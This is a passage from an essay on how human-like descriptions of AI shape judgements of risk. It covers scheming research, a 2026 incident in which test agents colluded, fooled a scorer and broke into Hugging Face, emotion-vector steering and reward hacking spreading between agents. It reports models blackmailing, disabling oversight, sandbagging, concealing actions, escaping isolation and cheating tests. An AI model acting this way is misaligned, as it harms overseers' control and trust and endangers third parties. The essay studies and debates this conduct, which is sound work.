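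The effects also varied with self-reported knowledge of finance. Among participants who said they knew little, each additional point of human-likeness lowered perceived risk by 0.093 through trust in the adviser's competence, and its direct effect was indistinguishable from zero. Among those who said they knew a lot, each point lowered perceived risk by 0.060 through trust in competence but raised it by 0.161 directly. A human-like adviser may reassure novices while making more knowledgeable people suspicious, though all of these effects are small on a seven-point scale.

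The experiment was too weak to show whether human-likeness causes any of this. Suppose that each point of perceived human-likeness adds 0.218 to trust in competence. The friendly style, which added 0.29 points of human-likeness, would then raise trust by about 0.06, but the margin of error with samples of this size is about 0.10. The expected change in perceived risk is only 0.02, with a margin of error of nearly 0.18. The researchers should therefore have expected to find no effect on trust, whether or not their theory is true.

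Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar did find that people were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot, even when it was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The conversational manner weakened participants' belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar adds that such a chatbot seems to tailor its reply to the user's question. That could make it more convincing without making it seem more like a person.

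### Voices that people enjoy

In October 2026, the University of Kansas announcement *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* described a survey of 277 people who use assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Andrew Chen and his team found that users who saw their assistant as more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to give it up. Human-likeness was related to perceived risk mainly through enjoyment. Perceived risk also fell faster the more comfortable people felt. The announcement does not give the sizes of these effects.

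Chen argues that users judge the technology by how it makes them feel because they cannot easily inspect it. If it has a friendly voice, he says, they tend to trust it and "forget about the security risk". This is plausible, and it would be a problem, because users cannot tell from a pleasant voice where the recordings go.

However, the team used a structural equation model, which fits several linked regressions at once. The researchers choose the direction of cause and effect in such a model, and answers collected at a single moment will often fit the reverse direction just as well. People who don't worry about privacy may relax, enjoy the assistant more and describe it more warmly. The survey also covered only users, so it left out anyone who never bought a talking speaker because they found it too unsettling.

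### Less worry about the assistant, more about AI

In the Kansas survey, human-likeness seems to go with less worry, but the national panel both saw more mind in AI and felt more threatened than the Prolific sample did. These results are compatible, partly because the surveys asked about different dangers. A user thinking about Alexa considers whether someone might steal their data, while a person thinking about AI as a whole may consider jobs, future generations or losing control. The same person can trust an assistant and still expect AI to put drivers out of work.

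"Human-like" can also mean different things. In a product, it usually means a friendly manner, and people tend to take friendliness as a sign of good intentions. When people imagine AI in general as human-like, they may think of a machine that makes its own plans. In Pauketat and colleagues' experiments with the invented assistant Corion, autonomy made AI seem threatening more consistently than feeling did. The same ability can also be welcome in one setting and alarming in another. For example, an investor wants a clever adviser but might not want every company and government to have one.

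Control probably also matters. People choose their voice assistant and can unplug it, but they can't opt out of AI's effects on the economy. In Kim and McGill's experiments, too, human-likeness reassured only people who felt powerful.

This explanation is conjecture, because the product studies did not ask participants about AI as a whole. Researchers could test it by asking the same people how human-like their own assistant and AI in general seem, and how much they worry about each. If the explanation is right, a friendly assistant should make people worry less about that assistant but barely change how much they worry about AI in general.

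### Which came first

If people who see AI as human-like turn out to be more afraid of it, their fear may have come first. According to the three-factor theory, people anthropomorphise more when they need to predict something that could affect them, and in the 2026 experiment participants used more human-like phrases after reading alarming articles. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether fear makes people see AI as human-like or seeing it that way makes them afraid.

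Experience with AI could also affect both whether people picture AI as a person and whether they worry about it, which would create a correlation between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 200 people use AI every day. Of the 100 daily users, 60 picture AI as a person, and 30% of daily users are worried about it whether or not they picture it that way. Of the other 100, 20 picture it as a person, and 60% are worried, again regardless of how they picture it. Overall, 30 of the 80 people who picture AI as a person are worried (38%), compared with 60 of the 120 who don't (50%). A survey that ignored experience would seem to show that picturing AI as a person makes people less worried.

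The 2024 survey suggests that human-likeness could appear to calm people or to frighten them, depending on which kind of familiarity with AI a researcher leaves out. When Pauketat and colleagues broke down the gaps between their two samples, their figures implied that people with more exposure to AI products and stories saw more mind in AI but felt less threatened. People with more experiences with AI, such as talking to one, felt more threatened.

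Statistical adjustment can account only for factors that researchers have measured. The metaphor study accounted for how many AI tools people had heard of or used. Reani and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education and income, but acknowledge that participants' trust ratings may partly reflect earlier experience with AI.

Following the same people for a year would be more informative. If people who started describing AI in human terms in March were more worried by June, but people who became worried in March were no more likely to use human terms in June, fear would be a less likely explanation for the link between the two. Something else that happened in March, such as a new job that involved using AI, could still have caused both. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a more or less human-like assistant for several months, and the two versions would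 have to differ by much more than a friendly tone and a photograph.

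## How researchers and commentators describe AI behaviour

Most participants in the surveys and experiments knew little about how AI systems work. Specialists know more, but they also describe these systems in human terms. Shardlow and colleagues found such wording in about three-quarters of the research abstracts they examined. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) treats this as a limit on the research itself and proposes studies that avoid assumptions based on humans.

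The evidence about AI researchers comes from what they publish and how they argue, because none of the experiments described so far gave them different descriptions of the same system and compared their estimates of risk. Two disputes provide unusually clear examples.

### Apes, sign language and scheming

Safety researchers call an AI system "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

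Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe in a trailer, dressed her in clothes and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have been inventing a name, or she may have signed "water" because there was water and "bird" because there was a bird, and one episode is not enough to tell which. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of a signing gorilla named Koko, announced in 1978 that language no longer belonged only to humans.

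The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to take his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to the African jungle as an interpreter. He recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them demands for an orange. Terrace suggested that Nim had only learned to keep signing for things he liked until somebody gave them to him. Funders withdrew from the whole field after Terrace published his findings.

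Summerfield and colleagues blame the failure of ape language research on excitement about an astonishing idea, researchers' attachment to their animals and chance of fame, reliance on anecdotes without controls, and the lack of any agreed account of what would count as language. They see similar problems in research on AI scheming. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model pretending to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a test meant to keep bots out. People retelling the story often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

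They also object to studies that report only that models sometimes misbehave. A model's output is partly random, so it can occasionally give a bad answer without having a plan. In one well-known experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", then let them discover that their developers wanted something else and that an oversight mechanism could be disabled. Some models disabled it. If a person did this, we would probably suspect that they cared about the goal, but a model might have been following the most forceful instruction in its prompt. Researchers can find out only by varying that instruction.

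Some of the reviewed studies do include a comparison. In one, researchers told a model that its developers would not deploy it if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without this information, so the information caused the drop. The reason the model scored lower is less clear. Its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform, but it might have written that either because it wanted to be deployed or because it took the threshold as a hint about the desired score.

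Comparing models with people can also weaken a sinister interpretation of their behaviour. In another study, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often switched to that answer but mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases, and some researchers took the omission as a sign of deceit. But people often fail to mention what influenced them without meaning to deceive anyone. If the crime metaphors worked as Thibodeau and Boroditsky believe, most of the readers swayed by a metaphor did not mention it and were not trying to deceive anyone. The comparison with humans therefore suggests that a model might leave out the hint either because it is lying or because it doesn't know its own reasons.

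### When a study needs a control

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, worked on four of the papers under discussion. He welcomed the criticism and agreed with much of it, but argued that whether a study needs a control depends on its purpose.

Researchers need controls to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, because anyone can make a model do almost anything by instructing it to. One demonstration may be enough to show that a model can do something, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to have happened by luck. Hubinger conceded that researchers easily overestimate how sophisticated a behaviour is. Controls matter least in red-teaming, where testers deliberately look for failures, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules.

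The "water bird" example does not meet this standard. It was a single demonstration offered as proof of an ability, and the two signs could easily have followed each other by chance.

Anthropic's simulation in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair is a harder case. Summerfield and colleagues objected that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the model's goal, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Hubinger replied that the experiment was a stress test and that Anthropic had said so prominently. They largely agree about what the experiment found. The danger is that readers may, without noticing, judge the model as they would a person. We expect people's characters to be fairly stable, so when someone commits blackmail, we conclude that they are the sort of person who would do it again. A model's behaviour may depend much more on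 the role its prompt gives it.

Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly without hurting anyone. Hubinger accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. If a model plays characters who have beliefs and desires, then mental terms are right for those characters, whatever is true of the actor. Most users meet the same default character, so its desires matter a great deal for safety. How useful mental terms are depends on how consistent that character is across situations, which researchers have to measure.

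Hubinger rejected the complaint about mental terms because he thought removing them would make papers much harder for outsiders to understand and bring no scientific benefit. Another researcher added that deception cannot be defined without such terms, since one agent deceives another by trying to make it believe something that the first does not believe. Banning them would therefore prevent researchers from stating the hypothesis that an AI is deceptive, as well as from exaggerating. Researchers can keep a term and still test whether it applies, as Terrace did when he found that the chimpanzee Nim was not producing sentences.

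It is hard to say how much the human analogy contributed to the weak studies. Summerfield and colleagues show that some conclusions went further than the evidence, but they list publicity and ambition among the causes of this problem in the ape research. Either could have led researchers to overstate their findings even if they never thought of a model as a person.

### What the fear of anthropomorphism cost

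Research on animals also shows that people can be too cautious about anthropomorphism. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, published when GPT-4 was a leading model, describes how scientists became so wary of it that they overlooked animals' real abilities.

Researchers who study animals had reasons to be wary of describing them in human terms. In 1882 George Romanes, a friend of Darwin, wrote of scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that took revenge after a failed hunt. Later, crowds admired a horse called Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An investigation showed that he was reading the questioner's body language. In 1913 the psychologist John Watson called on his colleagues to stop referring to consciousness. The behaviourists who followed him studied measurable behaviour, typically a rat pressing a lever for food.

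Their experiments were careful, but the task was too narrow for an animal to show that it could do anything more complicated. When Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees fishing for termites with sticks in 1960, many scientists doubted her and criticised her as sentimental. Researchers have since found tool use in crows, problem-solving in octopuses and a grasp of abstract rules in bees.

A well-controlled experiment can miss an animal's ability for simple reasons, such as equipment that doesn't suit the animal's body. Gibbons ignored tools that researchers had laid on the ground, and seemed unable to use them. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants failed a test of self-recognition because the mirrors were too small. A better control group would not have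 revealed either mistake. The researchers had to imagine the task from the animal's position, which a strict rule against anthropomorphism discourages.

Asterisk gives a similar example from AI. GPT-3 often failed math word problems until users added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which led it to write out the steps it needed. Someone who thought of the model as just a next-word predictor had less reason to try this.

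The essay also warns that users' expectations can influence the model itself. Janus, a name shared by two people who have spent long hours experimenting with language models, told the magazine that a user's beliefs about a model affect everything the user writes to it. A model may behave simply or seem conscious because the user treats it that way. A tacit analogy could then lead users to elicit evidence for it, as Nim's trainers did by prompting him.

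Researchers cannot use the history of ape language studies or of chimpanzee tool use to decide how cautious to be about AI scheming. Both histories are persuasive partly because we now know how they turned out. Chimpanzees do use tools. The usual view is that apes did not master language, though Hubinger noted that the early studies may have been closer to the truth than Summerfield and colleagues allow. A scientist in 1960 who trusted comparisons with humans would have been right about tool use and probably wrong about language, but would have had to run the studies to find out.

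### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The fullest outside account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading messages and transcripts.

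OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code, but some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by creating folders in a shared store of software packages. Within hours, some had worked out how to calculate the secret codes directly.

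That would have been enough to pass, but the agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI had not built such a check. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model chiefly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company had not meant to release.

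On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold these events for general readers in a widely shared essay. He described three AI "civilizations" that rose and fell in turn, and compared two agents, which coordinated the others, to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. News coverage was dramatic too. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said that the agents had "built an organization". The table compares some of METR's wording with later versions.

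| METR | Patel or Axios |
|---|---|
| Agents "expressed great excitement" | Agents "became giddy with excitement" (Patel) |
| "Self-risking experiments" | "Kamikaze watchers" (Patel); "They sacrificed their own" (Axios) |
| A "key coordinator and assigner of tasks" | "Alexander the Great" (Patel); "the new boss" (Axios) |
| Agents on an unsanctioned message board | A "civilization" (Patel) |

In the first row, a statement about what agents wrote has become a statement about what they felt. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but this doesn't show that it felt excited, just as writing an indignant essay doesn't show that a model feels indignant. In the second row, METR used "self-risking" for experiments in which an agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others. "They sacrificed their own" suggests that the group did this to its members. The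 phrase has some basis, because METR found that some agents put considerable pressure on others, but it omits that agents also volunteered.

Some of the human terms came from the agents and others from the investigators. The agents called themselves a "collective", and Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* notes that they also wrote of "sacrifice". OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. In places it replaced the original words with "[Excitement]", and readers cannot check what those words were.

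AI systems also wrote some of the descriptions. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to other agents, though it says these agents are often unreliable. One transcript showed an agent using stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The agent analysing it did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another agent to review the episode, and that agent replied that the first analysis may have made the behaviour sound too worrying. An expert who relied on such summaries could underestimate a risk without drawing any analogy to humans.

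### Objections to the human version

Marcus's *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026) reprints the core of a reply by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who went through Patel's essay phrase by phrase. Seth objected that agents do not feel time passing, become giddy, want things, assume things or die. He argued that such language distracts people from OpenAI's lax testing, leads them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

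His list mixes two kinds of mental term. "Giddy" and "felt" attribute experience, while "assumed" and "figured out" attribute agency. The only evidence of experience Patel offered was the agents' own text. METR uses agency terms throughout, including in its main finding about motive, which is that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they believed a scorer would examine their transcripts. Without "believed" or a substitute for it, that finding would not explain the attack, since the agents already had the codes.

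Seth preferred to say that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". This mechanomorphic analogy avoids attributing feelings to the agents, but it has its own faults and needs as much checking as a human analogy. Nobody wrote code telling the agents to attack Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board at the time, more than 90% joined in, while at least one decided to stay out because it judged the activity malicious. To explain the difference, we would have to look at what each agent had read and how it reasoned about it, and the comparison to water leaves that reasoning out.

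Hurley's *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026) collects other responses. Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the White House on AI, recommended Patel's essay for its timeline but objected that the agents were not civilizations and had no desires. The day before Patel's essay appeared, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, responded to Yudkowsky's description of the agents as showing "self-sacrificing altruistic behavior" and "suiciding" for the swarm. She urged safety researchers to stay rigorous and drop words such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide".

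Yudkowsky's use of "altruistic" does not by itself show whether he slipped into the anthropomorphism he has warned against for two decades. The word also has a technical meaning in biology, where a worker bee is altruistic if its behaviour benefits other bees to its own detriment, whatever it feels. Yudkowsky may have meant something like that. The same problem affects any attempt to detect a tacit analogy in what specialists write.

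Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, attributed the incident to the race between AI companies, which rewards better models and makes security an obstacle. He told people to stop anthropomorphising and "follow the money". The investor Jared Kubin described the incident with almost no words for mental states, saying that OpenAI had let thousands of programs write to a shared folder and they wrote text files to it.

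### In defence of human terms

Henry Shevlin, another philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He argued that people who think of AI systems as tools will expect them to be more inert, passive and stupid than they are. Asterisk mentions that years earlier, Shevlin and Marta Halina had written that psychological terms such as "motivation" can mislead people about AI. The two positions are compatible, because a psychological term can mislead people about a system even if avoiding the term would hide something true about it.

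Patel replied to his critics in an addendum that he would call an alien species a civilization if it behaved like this, and that the agents' behaviour was impossible to make sense of without words like "intention" and "motivation". That is a good defence of "intention", but it does not justify "giddy" or "died". He thought the real disagreement was about whether smarter models with similar incentives to cheat could manipulate the training of their successors, and someone could believe they could whatever words they used to describe the models.

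An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon wrote the remark about "guys living in computers" that Cowen endorsed. Marginal Revolution also quotes Roon's caveats that, after a lot of reinforcement learning, misaligned models become obsessed with whatever scores them, and that a normally helpful model can be badly misaligned in certain domains. The attack on Hugging Face fits the first caveat rather well. A reader who pictured the agents as ordinary guys would have missed the strangest part of the attack, since few people would commit a crime to find out how an examiner marks an exam they could already pass.

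In Axios's *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research, said that the agents "aren't humans" but that it is extremely hard to discuss the incident without human terms. He compared earlier cheating to students looking at an answer sheet, and this incident to a whole class secretly planning to break into the teacher's office and rewrite their answers. The comparison conveys well that the cheating had become collective and involved tampering with records, but it also suggests things that may not be there, such as fear of the teacher. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* compared the attacker to a bear. A bear can be strong and persistent without much of a plan, so this comparison conveys the danger without implying a conspiracy.

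Hurley found that employers did not explain the split, since Kasirzadeh and Shevlin both work for Google DeepMind and disagree. Some commentators had theorised that Google's staff saw AI as normal technology while Anthropic's staff saw it as a kind of person. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman found the human descriptions of AI understandable but insisted that the technology is a tool, while Roon defended such descriptions.

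### One episode in three vocabularies

METR describes recurring episodes in which a coordinating agent appointed another as a "recruiter" to find agents with little of their computing budget left and persuade them to run experiments to benefit the other agents. In one type of experiment, an agent shut down the program it was supposed to break into, to test whether an easier version would load in its place. If it didn't, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. The following paragraphs combine these details into a single episode and describe it in three ways.

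In human terms, a leader sent a recruiter to find comrades who did not have long to live. The recruiter pressured one of them by appealing to its honour, and that comrade gave up its last chance so that the others might succeed.

A functional description refers to goals and information but not feelings. In these terms, one agent assigned a second to find agents with little budget left. The second agent sent a message arguing that the recipient could no longer score and that its results would help hundreds of others. The recipient represented its own chances as poor, treated the others' success as a reason to act, and shut down its target program.

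In mechanical terms, one process created a folder with a long name in a shared store. Another process read the name, which became part of a language model's input. The model's output included a command that stopped a program on another machine. The store did not supply a replacement.

All three could be true at once. They lead readers to expect different things, though.

| Question | Human version | Functional version | Mechanical version |
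|---|---|---|---|
| Would an agent with no chance of passing help again? | Yes, out of loyalty or under pressure | Yes, if it still gives weight to the others' success | No prediction without running the model |
| Would an agent that could still pass help? | Perhaps, if it is loyal enough | Less often, unless it puts the group first | No prediction without running the model |
| What if OpenAI closed the shared store? | The agents would find another way to talk | They would look for one while their tasks stayed impossible | Messages by this route would stop |
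| Might the agents resent being shut down? | Yes | No reason to think so | No reason to think so |

The human and functional versions differ most clearly over agents that still have something to lose. One agent wrote that its prospects might already be close to zero and concluded "Sacrifice rational", which suggests calculation more than devotion. Patel argued that other agents believed they were giving up something of value. Researchers could settle this by sending the recruiter's message to agents with solvable tasks and plenty of budget, and counting how many comply. METR could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

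According to Patel, agents in an earlier training run sent so many messages that the shared store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. It also wiped the messages, without realising what they were. Within days, agents in the new test were communicating again, using only the permissions they still had for installing software. A complete mechanical description would have included those permissions, but it would have given nobody a reason to worry about them. An engineer who thought in terms of goals might have asked what a persistent agent with an impossible task would try next. This case doesn't show how well such predictions do in general, but Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that human-like framing does better than the alternatives.

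The last row shows how the human version can mislead readers. Those who picture comrades will naturally wonder about grief and revenge, but nothing in METR's account of these episodes supports such worries.

Many critics care more about blame than prediction. In the human version, the leader and the recruiter seem to be the culprits. Matthew Kenney, whose post prompted Shevlin's, argued that such language shifts blame from the company to "some abstract entity". The researcher Johannes Klingebiel, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, similarly thought the phrase "going rogue" let the companies avoid saying "we messed up with our experiment".

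But the mechanical version above doesn't mention OpenAI either, and it blames nobody because it describes only processes and folders. Kubin holds the company responsible in his retelling because he asked where the humans were, a question anyone can ask in any vocabulary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, and failed to act on others. If we add that sentence to the human version, OpenAI looks like an employer who ignored complaints about its staff, and people readily blame such employers. In the experiments on blame, grammar also made little difference to the average reader.

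The vocabulary affects which of OpenAI's decisions people scrutinise. A mechanical description directs attention to whoever set the permissions on the shared store. A functional description also directs it to the people who trained a model to be highly persistent and then gave it impossible tasks. Their decisions may matter more for preventing the next incident, since closing one store leaves the model just as persistent. Catalini, who wanted the human terms gone, reached this conclusion through a functional description, saying that the agents were solving the problem developers had repeatedly trained them on.

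### Whether the words changed anyone's mind

The dispute shows that informed people chose very different words for the same transcripts and thought the choice mattered a lot. Seth worried about AI rights, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya expected people to use Patel's essay to argue for shutting down open-source AI. The dispute does not show that the words changed anyone's assessment of the risk, because nobody recorded what the essay's readers believed beforehand or gave a comparable group a plainer version.

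The facts may have changed Patel's mind first, and his dramatic language may have expressed his new view rather than shaped it. He had recently interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, and had been sceptical that models which cheat on tests could end up taking control. After the incident, he wrote that it had resolved his objections one by one.

Wording also does not easily explain the investigators' own views. Ajeya Cotra helped write the report, whose preferred term was "self-risking experiments" rather than "sacrifice", but she still concluded that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had also been exposed to human terms, however, because she had read far more of the agents' messages than Patel's readers had, and those messages are full of talk of peers, honour and sacrifice.

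## Whether comparisons with people predict what AI systems do

People who stop comparing AI agents to humans usually compare them to something else, such as a tool, a bear or water running downhill. The human comparison's flaws are therefore not enough reason to reject it. Whether it improves or distorts people's judgement depends on whether it leads to better or worse predictions than the comparison they would otherwise have used.

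Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents in some situation cheat nine times in ten. Someone who puts the chance of cheating at p will have an average squared error of

0.9 × (1 − p)² + 0.1 × p²

A lower score is better. A person who compares an AI agent to an employee among dishonest colleagues and predicts a 60% chance of cheating scores 0.18. A person who compares it to a tool following its instructions and predicts 5% scores 0.81, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by admitting ignorance and saying 50%. The human comparison helps here even though 60% is far from the true rate. If agents cheated only 5% of the time, the tool comparison would score better.

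### Assistants as learned characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, gives a specific reason to expect language models to resemble people. Developers first train a model to predict how a text continues, using a vast collection written mostly by humans. To continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his friend is applying for, the model has to represent what he wants and what his friend doesn't know. It therefore learns to simulate many characters. Developers then train it to reply as a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues think this second stage mainly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already play. Like Hubinger, they think it reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the character, whether or not the model itself has them.

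This account can explain why a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people. A person who secretly plants flaws in other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious, and the model seems to have learned to play such a person. Someone who thinks of the model as a tool would expect it to write insecure code but otherwise behave as before. The wider malice did not appear when the training requests openly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying, but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

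These results support the account less strongly than a successful forecast would, because it was partly built to explain results like them. It can also accommodate many cases that seem to contradict it. For example, models have made mistakes that few people would, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that a model may be trying to play a competent person without having the ability, just as a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write a scientist who thinks so too. That is plausible, but it means that behaviour unlike a person's often doesn't count against the account, even though human-like behaviour counts in its favour.

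Marks and colleagues do not know whether a model has goals apart from those of the assistant character it plays. On one view, the model is an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. On the opposite view, it is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals itself. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the assistant's next task. Heads meant a dice problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The assistant's preferences had affected the user's message, which a real conversation partner could not control. Marks and colleagues think most of the competing views can explain this result.

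Differences between language models and people also give general reasons to expect the comparison to fail. A language model has no body to feed or protect. It usually remembers nothing from previous conversations, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. Marks and colleagues point out that few fictional characters are comfortable with being switched off or used to coordinating with copies of themselves. A model has little human behaviour to imitate in such situations, and people have little human behaviour on which to base predictions about it.

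### Emotions, or concepts of emotions

The learned-character account suggests that a model should contain some representation of human psychology and use it when acting as the assistant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for one inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion they calculated a pattern called an emotion vector, roughly

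vector for "desperate" = average activity in the desperate stories − average activity across all emotions

The researchers could then measure how strongly a pattern was present in a new situation, or add it artificially, which they call steering. The "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose of painkiller a user claimed to have taken became more dangerous, although little else in the message changed. Steering with the "blissful" pattern while the model read about a task made it more likely to choose that task, and steering with the "hostile" pattern made it less likely.

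The patterns also affected serious misbehaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail simulation, an early version of the model threatened the executive in 22% of trials. Steering it towards desperation raised this to 72%, and steering it towards calm reduced it to zero. Someone reasoning from how people behave when desperate or calm would have predicted the direction of both changes.

However, they might have been wrong about what desperation looks like. In coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly, adding the "desperate" pattern increased cheating, sometimes while the written reasoning remained calm and methodical. An overseer who judges a model's state by its tone, as one might with a colleague, could miss this. The patterns are also mostly local. They reflect whichever emotion matters to the text at hand, including a fictional character's, and do not persist like a mood. An old insult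 may still affect the model's reply, because the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls anthropomorphic reasoning "essential" for understanding such models. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Anthropic has found concepts of emotions rather than emotions. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They argue that the model's emotion-related patterns change what it writes without reorganising how it processes information. If they are right, the human comparison may predict what a "desperate" model chooses to do, but not that its attention will narrow.

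The cosmologist Hiranya Peiris raises a different doubt in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026). She suggests that the model may be representing its situation, such as running out of options, and that the emotion vectors pick this up because people describe such situations in emotional language. She points out that in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, whereas desperation tended to rise before cheating. The "satisfied" pattern also rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

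These findings fit the human comparison better than Peiris suggests, because cheerful people can be reckless and people are often satisfied with wrong answers. But if good and bad moods can both lead to misbehaviour, a model's resemblance to a person doesn't help much in predicting when it will misbehave. Her proposed test would be more informative. In two episodes, Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, and Anthropic reported activity related to ideas such as "avoiding suspicion" but no emotion measurements. If the emotion vectors were flat in those episodes, a monitor for desperation would miss a model that deceives people calmly.

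According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), emotion vectors also change the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. A model evidently doesn't need a sophisticated mind to have these patterns, perhaps because they help it predict almost any human writing.

### Writing the predictions down first

People vary so much in loyalty and care that, after an experiment, it is easy to find someone who would have behaved as the AI did. To test the human comparison fairly, we have to say before the experiment what an ordinary person would do with the same instructions and information, and also what a tool and an alien would do. In the table, "tool" means something that carries out its instructions, and "alien" means a capable agent that aims for the highest score and has no human feelings or habits.

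| Question | Person | Tool | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it take a forbidden shortcut? | Rarely alone, more often once others get away with it | No, the instructions forbid it | Yes, whenever this raises its score |
| Will a colleague's warning stop it? | Often, but less so once the shortcut has official approval | It needs no warning | Only if the warning affects its score |
| Will it keep a bad habit on the next task? | Probably | No | Yes, if the habit still pays |
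| If it is excellent at mathematics, can it count mugs in a photograph? | Yes | Not necessarily | No prediction |
| Will writing stories about a saboteur make it sabotage people? | No | No | No prediction |

Someone who says only that an alien mind will be different deserves no credit for a prediction, because that claim fits any outcome and doesn't help anyone prepare.

These predictions are still open to bias because the experiments that test them have already taken place. It would be better to randomly assign forecasters to reason about a system as a person, a tool or an alien, then score their predictions of the results of unpublished experiments. A fourth group could choose its own method, which would show whether any of the comparisons improves on what people already do.

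### Cheating that spreads between agents

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School wrote down predictions in advance, basing them on research into how people follow social norms. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

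When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed everyone's submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These two groups may have differed in other ways, since cheats will appear more often on problems that invite cheating. But the effect was also large when Vaid controlled what the record contained. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

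The starting rate was 44%, much higher than 7%, probably because one sentence in the team instructions told agents that a submission was accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading this sentence, though they worked alone and saw no teammate's work.

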